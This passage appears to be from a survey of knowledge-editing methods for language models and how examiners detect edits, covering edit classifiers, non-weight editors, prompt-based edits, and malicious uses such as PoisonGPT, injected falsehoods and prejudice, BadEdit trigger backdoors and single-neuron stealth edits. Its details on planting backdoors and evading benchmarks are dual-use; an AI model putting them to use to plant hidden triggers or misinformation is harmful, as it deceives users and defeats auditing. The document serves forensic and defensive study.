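|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| ROME | 41.0% | 54.2% | 2.5% |
| MEMIT | 25.8% | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| MEND | 3.9% | 12.1% | 13.3% |

ROME and MEMIT tie the new object to the subject much more than to the relation. We would expect this from their formulas, because the key comes from the subject. A question about when Microsoft was founded produces nearly the same key as one about who founded it, so the edited matrix shifts the output towards "Steve Jobs" in much the same way for both questions. MEND learns from the whole prompt and overfits to both the subject and the relation.

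Editing many facts in one batch hardly reduced the problem, and training on paraphrases made it worse on questions with other answers. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), makes the edited model's internal state and output resemble those of an unedited model that has read the new fact in its prompt. With ROME on GPT-J, LTI cut the new object's probability on other questions about the same subject from 54.2% to 10.2%. The new object was still more probable than the old one for 96.3% of paraphrases, down from 99.3%.

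LTI was designed to improve reasoning, but it also weakens the signal that an overconfidence test relies on. The early stopping in ENCORE should also weaken this signal.

### Confident true facts cause false alarms

A model can also be confident because it knows the answer well. Strong models know more answers well, which narrows the gap in confidence between edited and unedited facts. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama 3's average probabilities for known and newly edited facts were close, so the two groups probably overlap.

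The detection experiments may understate how hard it is to detect edits. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, found that GPT-J could answer only 34% of the CounterFact prompts and 25% of the zsRE questions that have single-token answers. The model therefore probably didn't know many of the facts that Youssef and colleagues used as unedited examples, and its low confidence would make them easy to recognise as unedited. An examiner who asks about famous people and places would be asking about more facts that the model knows.

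*Has this Fact been Edited?* also ran a harder test, which paired each edited fact with an unedited one that had the same object. For example, the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin was paired with the true claim that Marlene Dietrich was born there. For MEMIT edits to GPT-J on zsRE, F1 fell from 88.7% to 71.3%. Recall was still 91.1%, so precision must have fallen from 87.7% to about 59%, which means the classifier flagged roughly 64% of the unedited facts as edited.

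False alarms would also outnumber real edits in most searches, because edited facts are rare. Suppose 10 facts on a list of 10,000 are edited. At the error rates for MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, the classifier would find about eight of them and wrongly flag about 2,000 others. For ROME on zsRE, the best setting, it would find nearly all ten and wrongly flag about 140 others. The examiner could then check the flagged answers against a reliable source and quickly clear the true ones.

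An examiner who has the base model can compare the entropy of both models' answers, as Sun and colleagues do, to account for the base model's confidence.

### Classifying the kind of edit

Some edits are legitimate corrections, so detecting an edit doesn't show whether it was harmful. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, therefore tried to identify the type of edit. Their benchmark has 1,432 prompts in six categories: factual updates, misinformation, offensive content, bias, harmful advice (which they call "behavioral misleading") and unedited knowledge.

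The experiments covered four models and three editors that can handle statements without a clear subject and object. FT-M fine-tunes one feed-forward layer, UnKE optimises a transformer layer, and GRACE stores edits outside the base weights. Five classifiers used hidden states. Three others used BERT, a small language model, to process the prompt and answer, and two of these also used token probabilities.

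The average F1 score was 0.745, and the best classifier still mislabelled 13.8% of the test prompts. Among the classifiers that used hidden states, logistic regression generally did best (0.767 to 0.847), while AdaBoost scored only 0.497 to 0.646.

Unedited knowledge was the hardest category for the classifiers. Adding detailed token probabilities to the text reduced the average number of edits they mistook for unedited knowledge from 33.6 to 12.7, but raised the number of unedited prompts they mistook for edits from 23.6 to 30.6, out of about 83 in the test set. One classifier labelled an unedited answer about how to become an adult film star as harmful advice, apparently because the model had given most of the words a probability above 0.9.

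The classifiers may also have recognised the topic of a question instead of evidence of an edit. BERT scored 0.72 to 0.82 from the text alone, and a question about a politician's office is easy to distinguish from one that invites prejudice. UnKE almost never succeeded in editing GPT-2 XL, where 1.4% of answers matched the target both before and after editing. Logistic regression still scored 0.809 on these edits. Li and colleagues conclude that failed edits leave traces, but the classifiers also made many errors on unedited models. A classifier that relied on topic would make such errors, because the correct label for an unedited model is "unedited" whatever the topic.

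Transfer between editors was mixed. In 111 of 144 comparisons, classifiers kept more than 60% of their original performance on edits from an editor they hadn't trained on. They performed especially poorly on unedited knowledge in these tests, with an average F1 score of 0.34 for logistic regression and 0.56 for the best BERT classifier.

### Old answers in the middle layers

Hidden states can also contain the answer that an edit was supposed to replace. Patil and colleagues looked for it with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the model's output matrix to show which words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

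They collected up to 20 candidate answers in two ways. Head projection takes the most probable words at several layers. Probability delta takes the words whose probabilities rise or fall most between consecutive layers, because an old answer may appear in the middle layers and then disappear. An attack succeeds if the old answer is among the candidates.

The table shows success rates for head projection, then probability delta, on facts that GPT-J knew. Each edit changed the answer to either the meaningless word "dummy" or an ordinary false object.

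| Editor and new answer | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, "dummy" | 36.8% / 37.7% | 36.8% / 59.1% |
| ROME, false object | 99.2% / 99.8% | 20.7% / 45.1% |
| MEMIT, "dummy" | 67.1% / 72.6% | 88.6% / 88.1% |
| MEMIT, false object | 98.6% / 98.8% | 89.7% / 80.6% |

These results suggested in 2023 that edits leave much of the old knowledge in place. But the near-perfect scores on CounterFact probably overstate how much survives. CounterFact replaces one language with another, or one city with another, so the new answer may lead the model to produce related words. A list of twenty candidates for a mother tongue could easily include French even if the model no longer associates it with Danielle Darrieux. Ruling this out would require measuring how often the method lists the right answer for facts the model never knew.

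An editor can remove many of these traces deliberately. When Patil and colleagues changed ROME's objective to make the predictions at intermediate layers as uncertain as possible, neither logit-lens attack succeeded on more than 2.4% of CounterFact facts. Rephrasing the question still recovered the old answer in 28% of cases.

Later work found that changing the input or the edited matrix can bring old answers back. Besides training vectors, Baser and colleagues searched for a prefix of ordinary tokens, which someone could type into a chat window. It restored the original model's top prediction for 49.0% of edited facts. Their method also raised factual recall in unedited models by an average of 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting. A model that switches to a correct answer after such a prefix may therefore have stored the fact all along and never been edited.

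### The need for a list of suspect facts

All these classifiers can test only the facts on the examiner's list. Youssef and colleagues left for future work the question of whether a model had been edited at all.

KSTER and EditScope relax this requirement, but KSTER needs both checkpoints and EditScope needs training on edits to the original model. Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators and platforms make "edit auditability" a standard requirement, which could give examiners access to the base model.

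The overfitting that Zhang and colleagues found suggests a less demanding way to detect ROME and MEMIT edits, though it has yet to be tested as a detector. An examiner could ask several unrelated questions about each subject on a list and look for the same implausible answer across them. If the model assigned a high probability to "Steve Jobs" as the answer to questions about Microsoft's founding date, headquarters and main product, the examiner could reasonably suspect an edit. The examiner would need to know only the subject, not the relation or the new object. The examiner would first have to measure how often unedited models also give the same implausible answer to unrelated questions. Edits made with LTI would be harder to find this way.

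## Editors that leave the base weights untouched

Some editors leave the original weights unchanged. They store new facts alongside those weights and use them only when a test indicates that a question concerns an edited fact. Anyone with the complete release can run the same test, so these edits are often easier to find and remove than changes to the weights. But someone who has only the standard weight files will find no trace of them.

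### SERAC answers from a second model

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced SERAC, an editor that treats the base model as a black box. SERAC stores edits as text in a memory, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". A scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to a new question. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a small second language model, called the counterfactual model, answers the question using that edit. Otherwise the base model answers as usual.

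The researchers train the classifier and the second model once, on a collection of example edits, and can then attach them to any base model that splits text into the same tokens. Only the memory contains the specific edits, at about 3 kilobytes each, and an examiner who finds it can read them. Someone could encode the file to hide them, but the second model needs the text to answer, so the release must contain the text in some form.

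SERAC can also leave traces in behaviour. In a question-answering test, it took 92 milliseconds to answer an unrelated question but only 31 for an edited one, because the second model was much smaller than the base model. Someone who can only send queries could use that gap to detect edits, although there was almost no gap in the fact-checking and dialogue tests. The classifier also wrongly sent 3.3% of the hardest unrelated questions to the second model, which answered only about 4% of such questions correctly.

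### GRACE replaces one activation

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduces GRACE, an editor that adds a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key (a saved input to the layer), a value (a replacement for the layer's output) and a radius. GRACE finds the key nearest to the current input. If the input lies within that key's radius, GRACE returns the stored value; otherwise it runs the original layer. In GPT-style models, it replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

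To add an edit, GRACE saves the layer's input as a key and finds the value with 100 steps of gradient descent. If the input is close to an existing key with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius instead. If the answers differ, it adds the new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. Because nearby edits with the same answer can share a key, there can be far fewer keys than edits. A T5 question-answering model needed 137 keys for 1,000 edits, while GPT-2 XL needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits that each had a different sentence as the answer.

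An examiner can check which candidate questions fall within a key's radius, but can't read the key directly. Hartvigsen and colleagues used this check to measure how widely each edit applied. The examiner can also run a stored value through the remaining layers to see what answer it produces. Deleting the codebook undoes every edit exactly, because the base weights never changed.

Queries alone would probably miss many GRACE edits. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used GRACE to make 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2 7B. The model gave the new answer to 93% of the original questions but only 8% of paraphrases. As edits accumulated, the radii became too small to include rephrased questions. An examiner who asked about an edited fact in slightly different words could therefore get the original answer.

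### WISE keeps an edited copy of one matrix

Wang and colleagues' own editor, WISE, copies a single down-projection matrix, W, and edits only the copy, W_s. In Llama 2 7B, they chose layer 27 of 32. For a key k, the model uses the copy if

$$\|(W_s - W)k\| > \varepsilon$$

The left side measures how much switching to the copy would change the layer's output. Training pushes this value below 5 for unrelated text and above 20 for edited questions. The threshold ε is the smallest value that any edit produced.

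Because the routing test needs both W and the edited copy W_s, a WISE release includes both, and an examiner can subtract one from the other without finding the base model elsewhere. By default, WISE trains two sets of edits separately, lets each set change a random 20% of the entries, and merges the results. At most about 36% of the entries (1 − 0.8²) should therefore differ from the original. The random selection usually raises the rank of the difference, as RECT's deletions do, so an examiner can't infer the number of edits from the rank. But the examiner can run a list of questions through the routing test to see which ones activate the copy.

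After 1,000 zsRE edits with WISE, Llama 2 gave the new answer to 77% of the edited questions and 72% of paraphrases, and its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. Some failures were conspicuous, such as the answer "Wime Kaurismäki" after an edit that made Aki Kaurismäki the architect of Lahti Town Hall. An unedited model would rarely produce such a garbled name, so it could reveal an edit.

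### MELO selects adapters with an index

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines an index like GRACE's with LoRA adapters. Each batch of edits gets its own block, a low-rank update of the form BA, usually with rank two. The index stores a hidden state for every edit, groups similar states into clusters, each with a radius, and records which block belongs to each cluster. MELO adds a cluster's block to the weights only while processing an input that falls within that cluster.

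Yu and colleagues report that MELO needed only 0.12 million extra numbers to store 1,000 edits to T5-Small. That figure covers ten blocks in each of four matrices, with 100 edits per block, but excludes the index. With one hidden state of at least 512 numbers per edit, the index would hold at least half a million more. Most of what MELO stores about these edits would then be in the index, so an examiner should check it as well as the adapter file.

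### What happens when someone merges an adapter

If someone merges an adapter into the base matrix and deletes the separate file, the evidence of the edit is in the weights, as a difference from the original matrix whose rank can't exceed the adapter's. Merging all ten blocks from the T5-Small example would add an update of rank at most 20 to each of the four matrices, even though the blocks encode 1,000 facts.

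Merging also removes MELO's ability to choose between blocks. Suppose that it has two:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the index selects the first block for the key (1, 0), the output changes by (1, 0). After merging, both blocks act on every input, so the output for the same key changes by (1, 1). An unrelated key, (0, 1), would have activated neither block before merging, but its output now changes by (1, −1). MELO's published scores depend on the index, so they don't measure how well a merged version would work.

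No single matrix can reproduce GRACE's nearest-key rule exactly. With WISE, someone could replace the base matrix with the edited copy and discard the routing, at the risk of changing unrelated answers. For SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues suggest training a copy of the base model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the memory. The edits would then be in the weights, but ordinary training does not guarantee a low-rank difference from the base weights.

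### How much each editor stores

The down-projection in Llama 2 7B takes 11,008 inputs and returns 4,096 outputs. The table compares what each editor would store if it used this matrix, at four bytes per number.

| What is stored | Calculation | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rank-one update, as two vectors | 11,008 + 4,096 | 15,104 | 60 KB |
| One GRACE entry | 11,008 + 4,096 + 1 | 15,105 | 60 KB |
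| One rank-two MELO block, without the index | 2 × (11,008 + 4,096) | 30,208 | 121 KB |
| One WISE side matrix | 11,008 × 4,096 | 45,088,768 | 180 MB |

A GRACE entry and a rank-one update each consist of an input-side vector and an output-side vector, but the GRACE entry also has a radius, which makes it one number larger. The rank-one update leaves its evidence in the matrix, where it generally changes all 45 million weights without enlarging the checkpoint. The evidence of a GRACE entry is the 60 kilobytes it adds to the release, since it leaves those weights unchanged.

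The WISE matrix takes up the same space whether it holds one edit or a thousand. It would add about 0.64% to the size of the model, and a GRACE codebook would need about 2,985 entries to reach the same size. An examiner could detect either addition by comparing the names and sizes of the stored tensors with those in the official release.

### Where the evidence would be in a release

These four papers measure how well the editors work, not whether an outsider can find the edits in a downloaded model. The edit-type classifiers that Li, Song and colleagues tested on GRACE don't examine a model's files either. The locations in this table are therefore inferred from the editors' designs and from how developers usually package models.

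| Editor | Standard weight tensors | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | Unchanged | The edit memory, the weights of two extra models, and code that routes questions |
| GRACE | Unchanged | Extra tensors for keys, values and radii, and code that wraps a layer |
| WISE | Unchanged | One or more extra tensors the size of a down-projection, a threshold, and routing code |
| MELO | Unchanged | Adapter files and their configuration, an index, and code that selects blocks |
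| Merged adapter | Changed | A difference of limited rank, with no extra files |
| Edit in the prompt | Unchanged | A system prompt or chat template, or nothing in the release |

Many models come with a chat template, a short piece of text and code that formats a conversation as input for the model. Someone could add a false statement to the template without changing any weights.

Standard loading software generally can't search a codebook or choose between two matrices, so a release that uses GRACE or WISE needs custom code or a changed configuration that calls it. The examiner can load only the standard tensors, using trusted code and a plain prompt, and compare the answers with those of the complete release. If the answers differ under the same sampling settings, something outside the standard weights is responsible. This comparison doesn't require the original base model, but it requires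 questions that trigger the edits. It also can't rule out a second edit inside the standard weights.

If a company offers the model only through an online service, the examiner cannot inspect the files or the code. Measuring response times might help, as with SERAC. But GRACE slowed T5 by about a third whether or not a question matched an edit, and one merged WISE matrix added a constant delay of only about 3%.

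### Edits placed in the prompt

In-context knowledge editing (IKE), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts the new fact and a set of examples before the user's question so that the model answers from that fact instead of what it learned in training. This leaves the weight files unchanged. An online service, or an attacker who can intercept a query, could add the text without the user seeing it.

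In *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024, presented at NAACL in 2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the outputs reveal such an edit. They asked about 2,000 false facts from CounterFact, each with and without the editing text. They then trained a logistic regression on half of the examples and tested it on the other half. It classified each answer using only the ten highest next-token probabilities, which some commercial services report. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

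| Model | Edits detected | F1 score | Unedited answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 84.7% | 86.5% | 11% |
| GPT-J | 82.9% | 82.8% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.1% | 83.0% | 21% |

These results may be partly due to the long prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the editing text increased the average input from 8 tokens to 877, while the unedited examples contained only the question. Real services often put harmless instructions or documents before a user's question. A test of whether the classifier detects edits would need unedited examples with added text of similar length and format that doesn't change the fact.

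The original answer often remains among the likely outputs after an edit. In GPT-J, more than 60% of the original top predictions were still in the top ten. This led Youssef and colleagues to look for reversal tokens, which they insert between the editing text and the question to make the model ignore everything before them. They trained these tokens as artificial word vectors that bring the output distribution close to the model's output for the bare question. A second term in the training loss penalises changes to the answer when there is no edit.

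The next table shows how often the model's next token matched its original prediction. The results with reversal tokens are averages over five training runs, except in the row for ordinary tokens.

| Setting | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt, no reversal | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| One trained vector | 57.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Ten trained vectors | 71.6% | 82.5% | 84.4% |
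| Ordinary tokens, best run | 78.6% | 73.1% | 0.9% |
| Unedited prompt with trained vectors | 84.3% | 86.3% | 91.5% |

Trained vectors worked consistently on the two larger models, but their performance varied widely between runs on GPT-2 XL. They also changed about 8 to 16% of answers to unedited prompts, so Youssef and colleagues suggest using them only after a detector has flagged an edit. But if the detector wrongly flags a fifth of unedited answers, the vectors would still be applied to many normal questions.

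Ordinary tokens would be more practical because a user could type them at the start of a question, right after the hidden text. In the GPT models, the best single token was the marker for the beginning of a text. It restored 75.7% of original predictions in GPT-2 XL and 61.1% in GPT-J, probably because these models learned in training that the marker starts a new context. It didn't help Llama 3.1, and the search found no other ordinary token that did. The trained vectors require access to the model's internals, so a user of an online service couldn't add them without the provider's help. They would presumably also make the model ignore accurate information in the prompt, such as a recent news article that corrects an outdated fact.

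## Backdoors and misinformation planted by editing

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe publishing an edited model under a misleading name in 2023. They used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They called the account EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that released GPT-J. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, they stated on the model's page that it was for research and not from the real EleutherAI, but didn't mention the false claim about Gagarin. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

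Huynh and Hardouin don't say which layer they edited, and they show example answers but no success rate. The only benchmark they report is ToxiGen, which tests how models handle toxic language. The edited and original models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on it, but ToxiGen has no questions about the moon landing, so we can learn little from this result. Their company, Mithril Security, was also developing a tool to prove where models come from, which gave it a commercial reason to present the problem as serious.

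Huynh and Hardouin attached the edit to the phrase "first man who landed on the moon" rather than to a person's name, so a search for the edited subject in a list of famous people would probably fail. But anyone who compared the upload with EleutherAI's release would have found the changed matrix immediately.

### Injecting false claims and prejudice

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how often such edits succeed. They tried to make five models repeat 100 everyday falsehoods, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and 100 specialist ones, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination", using ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, or a false statement in the prompt. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from the published scores. "Synonym" means a question that uses a different name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines".

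| Method | Everyday: direct | Everyday: rephrased | Everyday: synonym | Specialist: direct | Specialist: rephrased | Specialist: synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 74% | 49% | 50% | 65% | 48% | 16% |
| One-layer fine-tuning | 60% | 45% | 49% | 51% | 37% | 32% |
| Statement in the prompt | 92% | 77% | 85% | 89% | 83% | 53% |

The averages hide large differences between models. ROME planted 90% of the everyday falsehoods in Llama 3 8B but only 45% in Alpaca 7B.

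Chen and colleagues conclude that everyday falsehoods are easier to plant than specialized ones. With ROME, most of the difference is in the synonym questions. A model probably produces similar keys for "vaccines" and "immunizations", so an edit to one affects the other. The keys for "osteoblasts" and "bone-forming cells" may be less similar.

They also planted prejudiced statements, such as one that people who do badly in maths are female. They then described a girl and a boy in a maths class and asked the model for the gender of the poor performer. After ROME edits, Llama 3 gave the prejudiced answer in 92% of the gender cases, up from 44%, and in all of the race cases, up from 15%. There were only 25 gender cases and 27 race cases.

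A single edit of this kind also raised the model's bias score on other topics, which Chen and colleagues call a "catastrophic impact on general fairness". But when a question can't be settled, their score counts every answer except "unknown" (or an equivalent) as biased. An edit that teaches a model to name a group in answer to one such question could make it guess more often on others, without making it more prejudiced against any group. The effect also varied widely, with a standard deviation in the score of up to 15 percentage points across five ROME edits to Llama 3.

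### A backdoor built from MEMIT's update

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, treat a backdoor as a batch of edits that tie a trigger, such as a rare word, to a chosen output. Their update is the sum of two MEMIT updates:

$$\Delta W = R_bK_b^\top(C+K_bK_b^\top)^{-1} + R_cK_c^\top(C+K_cK_c^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of K_b are keys at the trigger word in different texts, and R_b contains the changes that produce the attacker's chosen output. K_c and R_c come from the same texts without the trigger, and the term containing them preserves normal answers. BadEdit changes the down-projections in layers 15 to 17 of GPT-2 XL or 5 to 7 of GPT-J. With 15 texts, each used with and without the trigger, the change to each matrix has rank at most 30.

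In the next table, an attack succeeds if the trigger makes the model classify a film review as negative or a news story as sports. The accuracy columns show performance on normal inputs with a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Model and task | Attack success | Success after clean fine-tuning | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, reviews | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
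| GPT-2 XL, news | 99.95% | 99.9% | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| GPT-J, reviews | 100% | 89.3% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| GPT-J, news | 100% | 85.1% | 68.9% | 68.9% |

The backdoor largely survived fine-tuning on the full clean training set, although fine-tuning can erase ordinary factual edits. This is probably because few of the matrix's inputs on clean text resemble the trigger's key, so training changes the matrix's output for that key only slightly.

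Li and colleagues also varied the edited layer in GPT-2 XL. Attacks worked nearly every time in layers 15 to 35, not just in the three default layers.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss these edits

Benchmark scores barely change after a single planted falsehood or a BadEdit backdoor. The falsehood scores below are averages over five separate ROME edits. Natural Questions and zsRE test factual knowledge, BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and CoQA tests question answering in conversations.

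| Model and edit | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, one falsehood | BoolQ | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3, one falsehood | Natural Questions | 35.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, backdoor | zsRE | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, backdoor | CoQA | 44.5% | 44.3% |
| GPT-J, backdoor | zsRE | 38.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-J, backdoor | CoQA | 55.6% | 55.5% |

This is partly because benchmarks rarely include questions about the edited fact. If one question in a thousand is about it, a wrong answer lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points. That loss would not be noticeable, since the BoolQ scores after the five falsehoods were inserted had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Clean benchmark questions contain a backdoor's trigger only by accident.

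The scores also don't separate harmful edits from useful ones. When Chen and colleagues used ROME to correct errors instead, the BoolQ score fell further, to 59.9%. Their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, stayed at about 99.6%. That is implausibly high for an 8-billion-parameter model told to reply with only a number, so this test is probably a poor measure of damage to mathematical ability.

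The update formula provides another reason. If K₀ again contains the keys from ordinary text, ROME's total squared change to their outputs is

$$\|\Delta W K_0\|_F^2 = \frac{\|v^*-Wk\|^2}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The denominator is large when the edited key points in directions that are rare in ordinary text. In the earlier two-by-two example, C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal and the required change had a squared length of 5. The key (1, 1) gave a total disturbance of 5/1.25 = 4. A key of the same length would give 10 along the common direction and 2.5 along the rare one. An edit keyed to an unusual name or a nonsense word can therefore have relatively little effect on how the model handles the ordinary text in benchmarks.

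A large number of edits is easier to notice than a few. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that even dozens of edits can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and concluded that existing editors are impractical for production use. Such damage makes it harder to rewrite a whole subject area unnoticed, but the attacks described here need only one falsehood or one trigger.

### Would a list of subjects reveal a trigger?

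The weight difference doesn't show whether an edit is a false fact or a backdoor. In the two-by-two example, the rows of the update point to the subject or trigger whose key is (1, 1). The update changes a fact about Danielle Darrieux if that key belongs to her, but the same matrix is a backdoor if the key belongs to a rare word used as a trigger.

An examiner with the base model could therefore try KSTER, the subject-recovery method, on a backdoor. The examiner should use the model's vocabulary as the candidate list, because a list of people and companies wouldn't contain the trigger. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, far fewer than the 10 million names on which Sun and colleagues tested the method.

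Trying every three-token phrase would mean testing more than 100 trillion candidates. But a phrase's key probably depends heavily on its last word, so that word alone might score well enough to narrow the search. BadEdit would also produce some false leads, because its rows contain keys from the 15 normal texts, though those keys might indicate which task the attacker targeted.

The trigger's key may also vary with the surrounding text. Li and colleagues use several keys because they expect the trigger's representation to differ greatly between texts, but Sun and colleagues found that the keys of famous people changed little across prompts. An examiner should therefore test each candidate token in several sentences and check whether the highest-scoring tokens make the two models behave differently.

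These suggestions follow from the formulas and still need testing. Sun and colleagues tested KSTER on factual edits, and Youssef and colleagues did the same with EditScope and their reversal method. The backdoors that Khilar's method and WeightWatch detected came from training. None of these tests measured how often a weight-based detector would find a backdoor planted with BadEdit.

### Attacks that change a single neuron

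Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, describe an edit that changes far fewer weights. It repurposes one neuron in one layer to respond to a chosen prompt and push the model towards a chosen answer. This changes one row of the matrix that feeds the neuron and one column of the down-projection. In Llama 3 8B, that is about 8,000 of the 8 billion weights. A second version adds a new block and leaves the existing weights unchanged, so an examiner could spot it from the extra tensors.

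The edit is designed to affect one prompt and nothing else. In tests on Llama 3, GPT-J and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, almost no other prompts in the dataset activated the neuron when it was in a middle or late layer. Sutton and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance that a random prompt will do so. They state it in terms of the "intrinsic dimension" of the model's hidden states, but substituting their definition gives a simpler form:

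$$P(\text{a random prompt activates the edit}) \le \sqrt{P(\text{two random prompts are hard to separate})}$$

Two prompts are hard to separate if their hidden states fail a test of how far apart they are. If one pair in a million failed this test, at most one prompt in a thousand would activate the edit. When prompts are easy to separate, a developer can therefore make a precise correction, but an attacker can also hide a precise change.

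Sutton and colleagues call these attacks "undetectable", which is reasonable if the examiner can only send prompts. They also tried triggers that contained random typos or followed an out-of-place sentence, which few test sets would include. But subtracting the base model's weights from the edited model's would show one changed row and one changed column, much like the trace left by Knowledge Neurons.

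The difference in each of the two matrices has rank one, as after a ROME edit, but KSTER would misread it. In a two-neuron example, the change to the down-projection might be

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The row factor, (0, 1), identifies the changed neuron but contains no information about the prompt. That information is in the changed row of the other matrix. An examiner could compare this row with the hidden states produced by a list of candidates, but the list would have to contain whole prompts instead of names. Without the base model, the examiner could look for a neuron with unusually large incoming weights, since the neuron has to respond strongly to its prompt. The examiner would then need to know how often such neurons occur in unedited models.

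### How serious is the risk?

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that editing poses a serious and neglected safety risk. Their case has four parts:

- Editing tools are easy to obtain, cheap, effective and hard to notice.
- Researchers have already shown how to use them for harm.
- Model-sharing sites don't verify how uploaders changed a model.
- Users and institutions pay little attention to the threat.

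There is good evidence that editing takes little time. MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds to edit ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and MEND takes less than 7 seconds once someone has trained its hypernetwork. Harmful uses go beyond planting false answers. The paper cites work in which adding a single unethical response with ROME made a model more willing to give others, even on different topics. In another experiment, edited models passed falsehoods to unedited ones in conversation.

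Youssef and colleagues say that changing so few weights makes an edit hard to detect, which is true for benchmarks and casual use but not for an examiner who has the base model. In their example of a dangerous release, an attacker fine-tunes a model to summarise news, edits in a few false facts and publishes it as an improved summariser. This edit is harder to detect because the examiner would have to find it among the changes from fine-tuning.

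The evidence of actual harm is much weaker. Every malicious use the paper lists is a research demonstration, and Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* also cites PoisonGPT to show what attackers could do. Chen and colleagues suspect that people have already used editing to plant harmful content in public models, but they don't name a case. These sources show that the attacks work but don't measure how often people carry them out. Some attacks may also go unnoticed, since users would probably mistake a planted falsehood for an ordinary model error.

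Youssef and colleagues consider the objection that unedited models already contain bias, falsehoods and possible backdoors. They reply that edits can be more targeted than these flaws, and so escape tests that look for broad patterns. They answer a second objection, that editing ruins models, by pointing to fixes such as the corrected version of ROME. Both replies are convincing for a single edit but much less convincing for thousands.

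It is less clear that editing gives attackers much that fine-tuning doesn't. The BadEdit paper makes the strongest case for a difference. In its tests on GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning on 67,349 examples took 7,780 seconds and lowered the CoQA score from 44.5% to 31.6%, while BadEdit took 120 seconds and lowered it to 44.3%. But the comparison didn't include LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning and can also create working backdoors.

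ROME's advantage over one-layer fine-tuning in planting a single falsehood depends on the model. In Llama 3, fine-tuning planted 88% of the everyday falsehoods, compared with 90% for ROME, and 67% of the specialist ones, compared with 52%. The two methods had similarly small effects on benchmark scores. On the two Mistral models, ROME was far more effective. An attacker can therefore often choose a method that doesn't leave ROME's rank-one trace, and a scanner that looks only for that trace would miss the edit.

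Youssef and colleagues want model-sharing sites to verify that an upload results from the training its publisher describes, whether that involved editing, adapters or fine-tuning. Repeating the training would be expensive, and Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the weights exactly. Anyone who repeated the training would still have to distinguish a small edit from the normal variation between runs.
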